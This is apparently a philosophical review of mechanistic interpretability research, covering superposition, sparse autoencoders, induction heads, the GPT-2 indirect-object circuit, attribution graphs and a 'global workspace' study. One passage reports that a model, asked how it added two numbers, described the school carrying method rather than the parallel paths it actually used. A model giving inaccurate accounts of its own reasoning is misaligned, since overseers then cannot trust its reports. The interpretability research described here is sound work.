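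Rabiza uses the same case to illustrate decomposition and localisation, the two strategies that Bechtel and Richardson described, and a further step called recomposition, in which researchers put the parts back together in a model to see whether they produce the phenomenon. Building a network by hand is a demanding form of recomposition, because the detector would probably have failed if the description had left out something important. The handmade network does not prove that the trained network follows the same steps, since different mechanisms can behave alike, and tracing the connections gives better evidence for that claim.

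Rabiza says InceptionV1 has between five and six million parameters, so the curve circuit contains about 1 per cent of them.

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define a circuit formally. If a network is a graph G = (V, E), where V is the set of units and E the set of weighted connections, a circuit is a subgraph C = (V_C, E_C), with V_C contained in V and E_C in E. Any selection of units and connections meets this condition, but they also require a circuit to be a minimal subgraph responsible for a task. This requirement excludes too much, because if two attention heads can each do a job alone, a minimal circuit contains only one of them. Both may still be components, as both kidneys are components of the body.

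### Three features in two dimensions

Superposition is the leading hypothesis for why a network would represent cars with units that mainly detect dogs. On this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction in activation space. This space has one dimension for each unit in a layer, so the layer's activations at any moment form a point, or vector, in it.

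Suppose a layer has two units, u1 and u2, whose outputs can be negative, and the network has to keep track of three features, A, B and C. It can represent them with three directions at angles of 120 degrees:

- A: u1 = 1, u2 = 0
- B: u1 = −0.5, u2 = 0.87
- C: u1 = −0.5, u2 = −0.87

When several features are present, the network adds their vectors. To read a feature, a later unit multiplies u1 and u2 by the two numbers in that feature's vector, adds the results and replaces a negative sum with 0.

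| Features present | u1, u2 | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −0.5, 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With one feature present, the reading is perfect. With two, both readings fall to half, and with all three, the features cancel out. The arrangement is therefore useful only if the features seldom occur together, which is true of many things a network has to recognise. Few photographs, for example, contain both a car and a dog. A layer with hundreds of units also has room for a very large number of directions that are almost at right angles, which interfere with each other much less than the three in this example.

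Superposition complicates the vertical organisation of a network but does not remove it. The unit u1 helps to represent all three features, and both units help to represent B. If activity along the direction for B is a component of some mechanism, then the activities of u1 and u2 are one level below it, but they are also one level below the activity for A or C. The parts overlap, so the hierarchy is not a tree in which every unit belongs to exactly one larger part, but the definition of a mechanistic level does not require such a tree.

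A more practical problem is that the activations alone don't determine which features are present. If u1 is 1 and u2 is 0, the input may contain A at strength 1, or it may contain A at strength 2 with B and C each at strength 1. In the second case, B and C together reduce u1 from 2 to 1 and cancel each other in u2. To choose between these explanations, a researcher has to assume something about how features normally occur.

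### Features found by sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder relies on the assumption that only a few features are present at a time. It is a separate network that researchers train on the activations of the network they want to understand. It converts each activation vector into a longer list of numbers, called latents, most of which are 0. It then tries to rebuild the vector by adding up one fixed direction for each nonzero latent. Training rewards the autoencoder for rebuilding vectors accurately and for using few latents. In the example above, it would rebuild the vector (1, 0) from A alone, because that takes one latent instead of three.

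Rabiza describes the best-known early result, which Trenton Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published in 2023. They trained sparse autoencoders on activations from a layer of 512 units in a small language model, using eight billion data points, and found more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A human evaluator found the features much easier to interpret than single units, without knowing which were which. Features also did better than units in an automated test, in which one language model described each feature or unit in words and another used the description to predict when it would be active. Activating particular features changed the model's behaviour in predictable ways.

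The last finding matters most for deciding whether these features belong to the model's mechanism. Latents are parts of the autoencoder, so researchers have to show that the directions they stand for do something in the original network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property:

- Information: the pattern varies with the property, so that one can predict the property from it.
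- Use: removing this information makes the network worse at its task.
- Misrepresentation: inserting the pattern when the property is absent can lead the network to treat it as present.

These conditions resemble the tests for components. The idle unit h3 in the enlarged exclusive-or network carries the information that both inputs are on, but the network doesn't use it, so h3 doesn't represent anything on this account. A latent that an evaluator finds easy to interpret could be idle in the same way.

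The number of features also depends on how many latents the researcher chooses. With more latents, one feature often splits into several narrower ones. Bricken and colleagues treat the number of latents as a way to adjust the resolution, but it is unclear whether any setting gives the network's own features.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders find a unique and complete list of features that cannot be divided further. To test for completeness, they took latents from a larger autoencoder and inserted them into a smaller one trained on the same activations. Some of the latents could replace similar ones in the smaller autoencoder, but others improved its reconstructions by adding information it had missed. To test whether latents divide further, they trained another sparse autoencoder on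 the directions that the first had learned. Many of these directions were combinations of others. A latent for Einstein, for example, broke down into latents for scientists, Germany and famous people.

The Einstein latent is hard to place in a hierarchy of parts. Its direction is roughly the sum of the other three, which makes it look like a whole with "scientist" as one of its parts. Yet people tend to regard it as a finer feature than "scientist" because it comes from a large autoencoder. Distinguishing content from vehicle helps again here. Einstein is a more specific content than scientist, but being more specific does not make it a part. The directions are the vehicles, and in this case the specific one is built out of general ones. An autoencoder with more latents therefore does not necessarily take a researcher to a lower mechanistic level.

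Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should either choose an autoencoder's size to suit their task or look for canonical units by another method.

### Dividing the weights

One such method starts from the weights. Activations show what a network does on particular inputs, but the weights produce those activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) proposed splitting a network's weights into components. The components must add up to the original weights, the network must need as few of them as possible to process any one input, and each component must be as simple as possible.

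In the three-feature example, the later units that read A, B and C from u1 and u2 have six weights in total, two for each feature. If only B is present, setting the weights for A and C to 0 makes no difference, because those readings are 0 anyway. So the six weights divide into three components, and an input with only one feature needs only one of them. The division is easy to see here because each component has its own unit. In a trained network, a component may be spread over many units or several layers, and a single weight may be the sum of contributions from several components.

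Braun and colleagues tested the method on small networks for which they knew the correct answer. It recovered features in superposition, separated computations that a network had squeezed into too few units, and found components that extended across layers. But it required a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings. Later in 2025, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey published an improved version in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. The new method splits each weight matrix into simple pieces, each of which reads from one direction and writes to another. During training, it estimates how much each piece matters for a given input and reduces the less important pieces by random amounts, which should leave the network's output nearly unchanged. It was less sensitive to its settings, handled slightly larger models and recovered the known mechanisms more accurately.

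This work also bears on whether weights can be components even though, like the bicycle's bottom bracket, they stay the same whatever the input. Parameter decomposition can show which weights matter for a particular behaviour, not just that the network needs all of them. A set of weights is a component in the mechanism for a behaviour if removing it changes that behaviour, and the same set can be irrelevant to other behaviours. It is less certain that the method gives a unique answer, because its requirements can conflict. Merging two components into a more complicated one may reduce the number that an input needs. Researchers therefore have to choose how to balance simpler components against fewer of them, just as they have to choose the size of an autoencoder.

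### One correct decomposition or many?

Williams and colleagues think researchers should stop looking for a single correct decomposition of a network. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells without treating any one of these as the true level of analysis. Similarly, one way of dividing a network may be best for controlling its output, and another for understanding how it generalises or for detecting deception. On this view, feature splitting is a problem only for those who assume there is a correct number of features.

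Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe that a trained network already contains an explanation of its own behaviour. This explanation, which they call the ur-explanation, consists of the network's computations over its learned representations. A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches the network's activations at every layer as well as its final output.

They support this with a version of the no-miracles argument, which philosophers use to defend the reality of unobservable things such as electrons. It holds that the predictive success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least approximately true. Neural networks also succeed on data they have never seen, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi infer that the networks' internal representations correspond to real structure in the world. They then apply the argument to researchers' explanations of networks. If an explanation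 successfully predicts the activations at each layer, and these activations behave like representations when researchers intervene on them, it would be a miracle if the explanation were far from the ur-explanation.

This is a good reason to believe that successful networks contain some structure for researchers to find. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi also conclude that the ur-explanation is unique, which doesn't follow, because matching the activations cannot by itself pick out the right parts. In the three-feature example, "A at strength 1" and "A at strength 2 with B and C at strength 1" both predict the activations exactly. A full record of the network's arithmetic also matches the activations at every layer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recognise that such a record is always available but is usually a poor explanation, because it is neither short nor illuminating.

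They also accept much of what Williams and colleagues say about purposes. How precise an explanation should be depends on whether someone wants to guarantee that a system is safe or only to steer it roughly. They add that every method relies on theoretical assumptions. Anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder assumes that features are directions and are rarely active. Some popular designs also require the assumption that a feature is not typically weakly active and important at the same time.

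*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) lists qualities that make one explanation better than another. One, taken from the physicist David Deutsch, is being hard to vary. The paper scores an explanation E as log Acc(E) − k(E), where Acc(E) is the probability that E gives to the observed data and k(E) measures its complexity. E is hard to vary if no small change would improve the score. Applied to sparse autoencoders, this would mean adding latents only as long as they raise log Acc(E) by more than they raise k(E). This seems to offer a way to choose the autoencoder's size without reference to anyone's purpose, though it still requires choosing among several measures of simplicity, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi note may rank explanations differently.

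Purposes can determine how finely to divide a network, but they can't make an idle part such as h3 contribute. Different purposes also can't reconcile explanations that contradict each other. *Evaluating Explanations* mentions two research teams that studied the same model and proposed inconsistent mechanisms for it. If one team says that a certain step takes place and the other denies it, at least one is wrong. Williams and colleagues' position is easier to defend when the decompositions are nested, as units are within a circuit, or when they group the same causes more or less coarsely.

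### Are networks too complex to take apart?

A more radical objection is that large networks cannot be explained by their small parts at all. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a commentary in AI Frontiers by Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, compares neural networks to the weather. Meteorologists don't follow individual molecules, because a system with a huge number of weakly connected, non-linear parts has properties that are easier to study at a larger scale. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend that research on neural networks also work from the top down. They favour representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many units that correspond to a trait such as honesty, and then strengthens or weakens those patterns.

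They also argue that any explanation short enough for a person to grasp has to leave things out, because an advanced model's weights take up terabytes. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, the model would be needlessly large. The omissions will tend to be the unusual cases that no simple rule covers, which are also the cases where a system is most likely to be dangerous.

Kästner and Crook answer an earlier form of the complexity objection by arguing that researchers do not have to examine every parameter. Researchers are looking for patterns, and one pattern may involve many parameters and occur many times in a network. The curve circuit has 50,000 parameters, but the procedure they carry out can be described in a few sentences. An explanation also does not have to reach single weights to be useful.

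This answer is convincing for particular phenomena. A mechanism is always a mechanism for something, so an explanation of how a network detects curves doesn't have to compress all the network's weights. But Kästner and Crook recommend mechanistic research because it should show how a system works as a whole and make it possible to anticipate failures on new inputs. The argument from size is strongest against that aim, since an explanation of one circuit, or of many, may still omit the unusual cases.

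Williams and colleagues reject the charge that the field is reductionist, because mechanistic explanation doesn't treat the lowest level as the most important or the most real. The disagreement about method is also smaller than it looks. A pattern of activity across many units is a direction in activation space, or something close to it, so researchers using representation engineering look for the same kind of part as those using a sparse autoencoder. They start with a trait and look for its direction, whereas researchers using an autoencoder start with the activations and then work out what each direction means. Finding and strengthening a direction for honesty is a step down from the behaviour to a candidate component, but it doesn't show which earlier parts produce that activity or which later parts respond to it, which are questions about horizontal organisation.

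The commentary also notes that models often keep their overall behaviour when entire layers are removed, and infers that the organisation of the components matters more than the components themselves. But removing a layer changes the organisation too. The result could equally mean that other parts can do the same work, or that the removed layer mattered only for tasks that nobody tested.

Several disappointing results are the strongest evidence for this case. In 2021, researchers looked for the sentences that most strongly activated a single unit in the language model BERT and found a clear pattern, but it disappeared when they used a different set of texts. In 2023, a team at Google DeepMind spent months identifying the components that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, used for one task. These components accounted for the model's performance less well when the task's format changed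 slightly. Google DeepMind later deprioritised sparse autoencoders, partly because they were worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in what users write.

Not every item on the list counts against decomposition. The commentary includes saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that seem to matter for a decision. One study found that some of these maps hardly changed when researchers replaced a model's layers with random values. This is a serious fault, but Rabiza notes that saliency maps are not mechanistic explanations on their own. The results for BERT and Chinchilla are more damaging, because researchers had proposed roles for particular parts and those roles did not hold in new conditions. These results show how easily a description of a part can depend on the examples used to find it, but they do not show that the models lack parts with describable roles.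 In Chinchilla, for instance, researchers may have found only some of the components.

Rabiza concedes that the largest networks may resemble non-decomposable systems, in which each part's behaviour depends heavily on many others. His two main examples come from the early layers of InceptionV1 and from a one-layer language model, while GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 layers and 175 billion parameters. Kästner and Crook are more hopeful because researchers can inspect and alter every part of a network, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain, and can build networks that are easier to study.

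Later in 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried the last of these suggestions in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained language models in which most weights had to be 0, so that each unit had only a few connections, and then removed everything that a model didn't need for a simple task. The circuits that remained were small, and many of their units corresponded to recognisable concepts. However, at a given size, making the weights sparser made the models less capable, and the team had not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. How far a network can be divided into understandable parts therefore depends partly on how its designers train it, and nobody has shown that the largest ordinary models can be divided this way.

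## How components are arranged in trained language models

Attention heads in a transformer affect one another through the residual stream rather than through direct links, so any head could in principle affect any head in a later layer. Two heads are connected if the earlier one adds information along some direction and the later one's weights respond to that direction. Researchers have to discover these connections as well as the components.

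### Induction heads

In 2021, researchers at Anthropic described a simple case in two-layer transformers that contained only attention heads. If a text contains A followed by B, and A then occurs again, a head they called an induction head raises the score of B as the next token. It can do this even for sequences that never occurred in the training data.

An attention head computes a query vector from the current position and a key vector from each available position, then takes information mostly from positions whose keys match the query. Suppose the text so far is "Mr Quill bowed. Mr", where each word and the full stop is one token. A head in the first layer adds to each position a record of the token before it.

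| Position | Token | Record added by the first-layer head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mr | none |
| 2 | Quill | preceded by "Mr" |
| 3 | bowed | preceded by "Quill" |
| 4 | . | preceded by "bowed" |
| 5 | Mr | preceded by a full stop |

In the second layer, the induction head at position 5 computes a query that matches the record "preceded by Mr". Only position 2 has that record, so the head copies the token from that position and raises the score of "Quill".

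Neither head can do this alone. At position 5, the first-layer head records only that the preceding token was a full stop, which doesn't help to predict "Quill". Without that head, nothing at position 2 links "Quill" to "Mr". The later head could match the second "Mr" with the first, but it would copy "Mr". The order of the heads also matters, because if both were in the same layer, the copying head would act before the record existed. A parts list such as "a head that records the preceding token and a head that copies" would fit that arrangement equally well, even though it wouldn't work.

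Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tested whether induction heads depend on a first-layer head by changing the architecture. They let every head compute its keys from a mixture of each token and the one before it, which supplies the information about the previous token that the first-layer head normally provides. One-layer models don't usually develop induction heads, but with this change they showed the same sudden improvement during training that larger models show when their induction heads form.

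The improvement was in in-context learning, the use of material in the prompt to make better predictions without changing the weights. Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads play a major part in it, even in large models and for more than literal copying. Their evidence was strongest for small models, where they could ablate the heads. For large models, they relied mostly on the finding that induction heads and in-context learning appeared at about the same time. They also acknowledged that the name had at first covered a loose cluster of behaviours.

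*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports later ablation experiments on larger models that had learned to predict artificial token sequences from the prompt alone. Setting the output of every identified induction head to zero reduced the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse than before but stayed above chance, possibly because it had another way to do part of the task or because the search had missed some of its induction heads. Ablating the same number of randomly chosen other heads had little or no effect, so the damage did not come just from removing many heads.

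The arrangement also has an etiological explanation, which describes how it forms during training. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, studied this in a simplified two-layer transformer. They proved that training changes the weights only within a 19-dimensional space, and found that three of these dimensions account for the induction head's emergence. The time the induction head takes to form grows with the square of the context length. These results explain how the two heads come to fit together, but not which other components they work with in a particular model.

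### The indirect-object circuit

In 2022, researchers traced a larger arrangement in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) measured 79.7 per cent accuracy on such prompts.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, explained the behaviour with a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes.

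| Class | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Signal at the second "John" that the name has occurred before |
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Record at the word after the first "John" that "John" came before it |
| Induction heads | 4 | Use that record to signal the repetition at the second "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry the signal to the last position and steer the name movers away from "John" |
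| Name movers | 3 | Copy the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its score |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the score of the name that the name movers copy |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy the name when the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues found the circuit by working backwards from the output. They ran the model on a normal prompt but replaced one head's value with the value it had on a prompt with three unrelated names, a technique called interchange intervention or activation patching. They let the change travel along only one path, for example straight to the output or only into the queries of the name movers, so they could identify connections as well as components. They found that the S-inhibition heads work mainly by changing where the name movers take information from, and have little direct effect on the scores.

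Induction heads show how a component's role depends on its connections. In the "Mr Quill" example, the head's output raises the score of the next word in a repeated sequence. In the indirect-object circuit, the S-inhibition heads use the output of four induction heads as a sign that a name is a duplicate, so the model avoids the repeated name. Describing these four heads as "heads that continue repeated patterns" would be correct but would leave out their contribution to this circuit.

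To test the explanation, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over similar prompts. The circuit alone kept 87 per cent of the difference between the scores for "Mary" and "John", so it is faithful on this measure. They also tested whether the circuit was complete and had no unnecessary heads. They concluded that the results supported their explanation but also showed gaps in it.

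### When an ablation changes nothing

The name movers put the right name into the output, but when Wang and colleagues removed all three, the difference between the two scores fell by only about 5 per cent. The backup name movers, most of which normally contribute little, began to copy "Mary" in their place. Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. Nobody trained GPT-2 small to keep working without particular heads, and it is not clear why the backup heads exist.

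A unit can be a component of a mechanism even if ablating it changes nothing. Otherwise, the name movers would hardly belong to the mechanism. Two variants of the exclusive-or network show why. One has an exact copy of h2, called h5, which also has a weight of −1 to y. The other has a backup unit, h6, which also has a weight of −1 to y and comes on if x1 + x2 − h2 > 1.5. h6 stays off while h2 works, but comes on if h2 is missing and both inputs are 1.

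The table shows the sum that reaches y when both inputs are 1. If the sum is above 0.5, y comes on, which would be an error.

| Units removed | With the copy h5 | With the backup h6 | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 | 1 − 1 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| h2 | 1 − 0 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 − 1 = 0 | 0 |
| The extra unit | 1 − 1 − 0 = 0 | 1 − 1 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In both variants, removing either h2 or the extra unit alone never changes the output, but removing both always does. Someone who ablated units one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Ablating the pair as well would show that at least one is needed, but not that the two networks work differently.

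Recording each unit's activity shows whether it shares a job with another unit or is only a backup. In the intact network, h5 is on whenever both inputs are 1, so h2 and h5 keep y off together. The backup h6 is always off in the intact network, so h2 keeps y off alone. Removing h2 while holding h6 at its normal value of 0 also reveals what h2 does, because the sum then rises to 1 and y comes on. Patching along a single path does much the same in a language model, because the other heads can't respond to the change.

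It is less clear whether h6 is itself a component. It contributes nothing to the intact network's computation of exclusive-or, so an explanation of that computation can leave it out. But an explanation of how the network withstands damage has to include it. Wang and colleagues' test for unnecessary heads counts such parts as members of the circuit. If F measures how well a set of heads performs and C is the whole circuit, a head v passes if there is some set K of other heads in C for which

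|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

is large. With K = {h2}, both h5 and h6 would pass. This is a sensible way to avoid discarding duplicates, but it also means that the 26 heads are not all at work when the model processes a normal prompt.

An ablation can also have no visible effect even though no other component takes over, because transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard size before they compute the scores for the next token. This rescaling can offset the loss of a head's contribution, or even more than offset it. Suppose the stream at the last position is (8, 6), which has a length of 10, and the score for "Mary" depends on the second number after rescaling to length 1, which is 0.6. Removing a head that contributed (5, 2) leaves (3, 4), which has a length of 5, so the second number becomes 0.8 after rescaling. The score for "Mary" rises, although the removed head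 was helping to produce it and every other head behaves as before.

A null result from ablation is therefore evidence against a component only if nothing compensated for the loss. Researchers can't check every combination of heads, because GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs and the number of larger sets soon becomes unmanageable. They can narrow the search using the connections they already know about. For example, a backup for the name movers has to be able to read the names and affect the output.

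Positive results can also mislead. Setting a head's output to zero may give later components a value they never receive in normal operation, so the damage may be due only to the unusual value. Craver and colleagues' matching condition addresses this problem, which is one reason to replace a head's output with an average instead.

### Attribution graphs

The work on induction heads and indirect objects focused on attention heads. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) points out that the induction-head framework leaves out the small networks of units that each transformer layer also contains. In 2025, Anthropic published a method that starts from those networks and treats features as the components.

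In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) first build a replacement model by substituting a "cross-layer transcoder" for the small networks of units in the original. The transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts what those networks would add to the residual stream instead of reconstructing its own input. Each feature reads the stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one.

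For a single prompt, the method then goes through these steps:

- Run the original model and record where its attention heads take information from.
- Hold these attention patterns and the rescaling factors fixed in the replacement model, and add corrections so that its output on this prompt exactly matches the original's.
- Calculate how much each active feature contributes to the input of each later feature. With the attention patterns and rescaling fixed, this is a matter of multiplication and addition. If a feature has an activation of 3 and contributes 0.5 per unit of activation, its effect is 1.5.
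- Remove the features and connections that hardly affect the output, and group features with similar meanings.

The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of which features contributed to which others on the way to the output. The graph describes the replacement model, so researchers still have to test it by changing features in the original model.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model Anthropic released in 2024. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas contributed to features for Texas, which combined with features for saying the name of a capital to promote features for saying "Austin".

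A list of these features would not show whether the model uses Texas as an intermediate step. The model could have learned to connect Dallas directly with Austin, with the Texas features activating only as a by-product, like the idle unit h3. To test this, the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento", so the Texas step affects the answer. But the graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. The two routes work in parallel, so "it reasons in two steps" and "it has memorised the answer" are both incomplete descriptions.

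Addition also uses parallel paths. For 36 + 59, one set of features estimates the answer at roughly 92, and another determines that it ends in 5 because the inputs end in 6 and 9. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, which is the model's answer. Neither path is enough alone, since the first leaves several candidates and the second fits 5, 15 or 85 just as well. Neither path needs the other's result, and the answer depends on how the two results combine, but a parts list could make "estimates the sum" and "finds the last digit" look like successive steps. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes the school method of carrying the 1 instead of these parallel paths, which is a reason not to rely on a model's own account of how its components are organised.

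The researchers selected these successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say that even those graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. The method also treats attention patterns as fixed, which is a particular weakness for questions about horizontal organisation. The crucial step in an induction head is that the later head finds the right position, but an attribution graph takes this step as given. It can show that information moved from "Quill" to the end of the text, but not why it came from there.

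### Training a simpler arrangement

Gao and colleagues simplify the arrangement itself by training weight-sparse models, in which most weights are 0. For a set of simple tasks, the circuits in one such model were on average about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text about equally well.

One of the tasks was to close a string in computer code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In an early layer, one unit responds to any quotation mark, and another has a positive value for double marks and a negative value for single ones. A later attention head uses the first unit's output in its keys, so it attends to the opening mark. It then copies the second unit's output, which indicates whether the mark was single or double.

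A list of the two units and the head would leave out which unit serves which purpose. If the connections were swapped, the head would use the kind of mark to find its position and would copy only the presence of a mark, without the information about which kind to write. Swapping the outgoing weights of h1 and h2 breaks the exclusive-or network for the same reason.

Because a minimal circuit can leave out duplicates, Gao and colleagues also ran the opposite test, ablating only the circuit and leaving the rest of the network intact. Performance on the tasks dropped severely, so the rest of the network had no adequate backup for the circuit. This doesn't show that every part of the circuit is needed, or that no part outside it normally helps.

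*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a follow-up, finds that a substantial share of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse models have describable roles. The share is far larger than in dense models, including Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model used as a control. A single weight in an ordinary model can be part of many circuits and do something different in each. If the finding holds widely, sparse training reduces the overlap between mechanisms as well as the number of connections.

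Circuits found in sparse models may not exist in ordinary dense models, even in a more tangled form. To connect the two kinds of model, Gao and colleagues trained sparse models together with "bridges", linear maps that translate between the activations of a sparse model and those of an existing dense one. A computation can then pass through some layers of each model and still predict text well. This shows that the two models' activations carry much of the same information at the bridged layers. It is weaker evidence that the models perform the same steps between those layers, since different steps can turn the same input into the same output.

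### A global workspace?

Each of these cases concerns a single task. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic make a claim about how a whole model is organised. They draw on global workspace theory from neuroscience, which holds that the brain has many specialised processors that work mostly in isolation, and that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that all of them can read. They ask whether language models have something that does a similar job, but take no position on whether the models have experiences.

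Their method finds, for each layer, the directions that dispose the model to say a particular token, now or later. It relies on a Jacobian, a table of how much each number in one vector changes when someone slightly changes each number in another. For layer ℓ, they calculate

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

where h(ℓ, t) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and t′ is the same position or a later one. They average over positions and over a thousand texts, so that the result reflects a general disposition and not the use of a concept in one context. Combining J(ℓ) with the model's final step, which turns vectors into scores, gives one direction per token. The researchers call the activity along a small number of these directions the J-space.

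The J-space accounts for less than 10 per cent of the variation in the model's activations, and typically about 25 of its directions are active at once. It carries meaningful content from about a third of the way through the layers until shortly before the output. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model studied, it often contained intermediate steps that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the model completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-space contained "spider". Swapping the activity for "spider" with that for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the expected new answer in 70 per cent of cases in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. This extends the result for Dallas and Texas to many more prompts, though a substantial minority of swaps failed.

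Other experiments tested whether different parts of the model use the same direction. The researchers replaced the direction for one concept with the direction for another, such as France with China, in prompts that asked for the country's capital, language or continent. Across 16 such operations on countries, months, animals and numbers, the expected answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the change. Swaps worked well for countries and badly for number words. So several operations can use the same representation, but the results don't show that every operation can use everything in the J-space.

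To test selectivity, researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it output Victor Hugo. But when it had to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. The pattern was consistent across eight passages. The model must therefore hold information about the language in at least two forms, used by different parts of the model. A list that included "represents the language of the text" would not distinguish these forms.

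The researchers also looked at the weights. In the middle layers, the small networks of units amplify J-space directions about ten times as strongly as random ones. About 1 per cent of the attention heads in these layers are especially good at copying J-space content from one position to another. Ablating these "broadcast heads" had very different effects depending on the measure:

| Measure | Broadcast heads removed | Random heads removed |
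|---|---|---|
| Share of the top 25 J-space tokens that remain, at the most affected layers | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Positions where the predicted next token changes | 5% | 2% |
| Rate at which the model reports a concept the researchers inserted (normally 0.54) | 0.09 | No reduction |

The broadcast heads are clearly important for reporting an inserted concept, but they may hardly matter for predicting ordinary text, so someone who measured only next-token predictions would miss their importance. The weak ablation result here may have occurred because the measure was insensitive to what the heads do, rather than because of backup heads, as in GPT-2 small.

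These experiments measured the effects of swaps and ablations and the strength of connections. The claim that the J-space works as a single workspace is an inference from those measurements. Anthropic published three invited responses in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). In one of them, Patrick Butlin and three co-authors distinguish three claims. The first is that a model has a set of representations that it can report and reason with. The second is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters and what effects it has. The third is that the stream has the full structure of a global workspace, including specialised modules that all receive the same information. They find strong evidence for the set of representations, some signs of a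 unified stream, and less support for the full workspace structure.

The claim about broadcasting bears most directly on horizontal organisation, but it faces a serious problem. The method picks out directions because they have large effects on the model's later output, so we should expect later components to respond strongly to them. Many separate mechanisms could each produce such an effect. Comparing J-space directions with random ones doesn't rule this out, because the random directions were not chosen for their effects. The selectivity results are harder to explain in this way. A direction chosen because it promotes the word "Spanish" did not influence the continuation of a Spanish text, though it easily could have.

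Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped to develop the workspace theory, emphasise that the J-space has no units of its own and consists of directions in the units that carry everything else. Their theory, by contrast, predicts that some brain cells specialise in the workspace. The brain also sustains the content of its workspace through feedback loops, which a transformer lacks while it computes a single token. If the claim is right, the J-space is a format that many components share rather than an extra component beside the heads and units, and it belongs in the description of how components are connected.

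Neel Nanda, who leads a team that studies language models at Google DeepMind, reports in his commentary that he reproduced the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model from another company. He is convinced that models store intermediate results in some shared form, but is less sure of the detailed claims about the structure of the J-space. On some prompts, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate step, so it is unclear whether the model took two steps on those prompts.

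The neuroscientist Erik Hoel is more hostile. AXRLab's *Anthropic's Global Workvibes Theory* reports his objection that the paper drops most of the requirements for a global workspace, keeping only those that naturally accompany the ability to report something. He also notes that the researchers set the boundaries of the workspace layers after seeing the data, which Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge for the boundary near the output. Hoel is right that the functional tests don't establish the architecture in the original theory. But the experiments with "spider" and "ant" test whether a model uses a concept to answer a question without mentioning it, which is more than being able to report it.

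The largest gap in the account is that it doesn't explain how information gets into the J-space. For example, the number of characters in a line of text is absent from the J-space when the model only has to decide where to break the line, but appears there when someone asks for the count. Something in the model must respond to the question and add the number to the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues have not identified the components that do this, so they can describe what the J-space contains and which later components respond to it, but not the connections that fill it.

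## Matching a network to an algorithm

We can describe the exclusive-or network in at least two ways. It computes OR and AND and then combines them, or it counts how many inputs are on and checks whether the count is 1. Both descriptions give the right output for all four input combinations, so we can't choose between them by looking at outputs. Causal abstraction is a stricter test, in which researchers intervene on the network and check whether matching interventions on the algorithm have matching effects.

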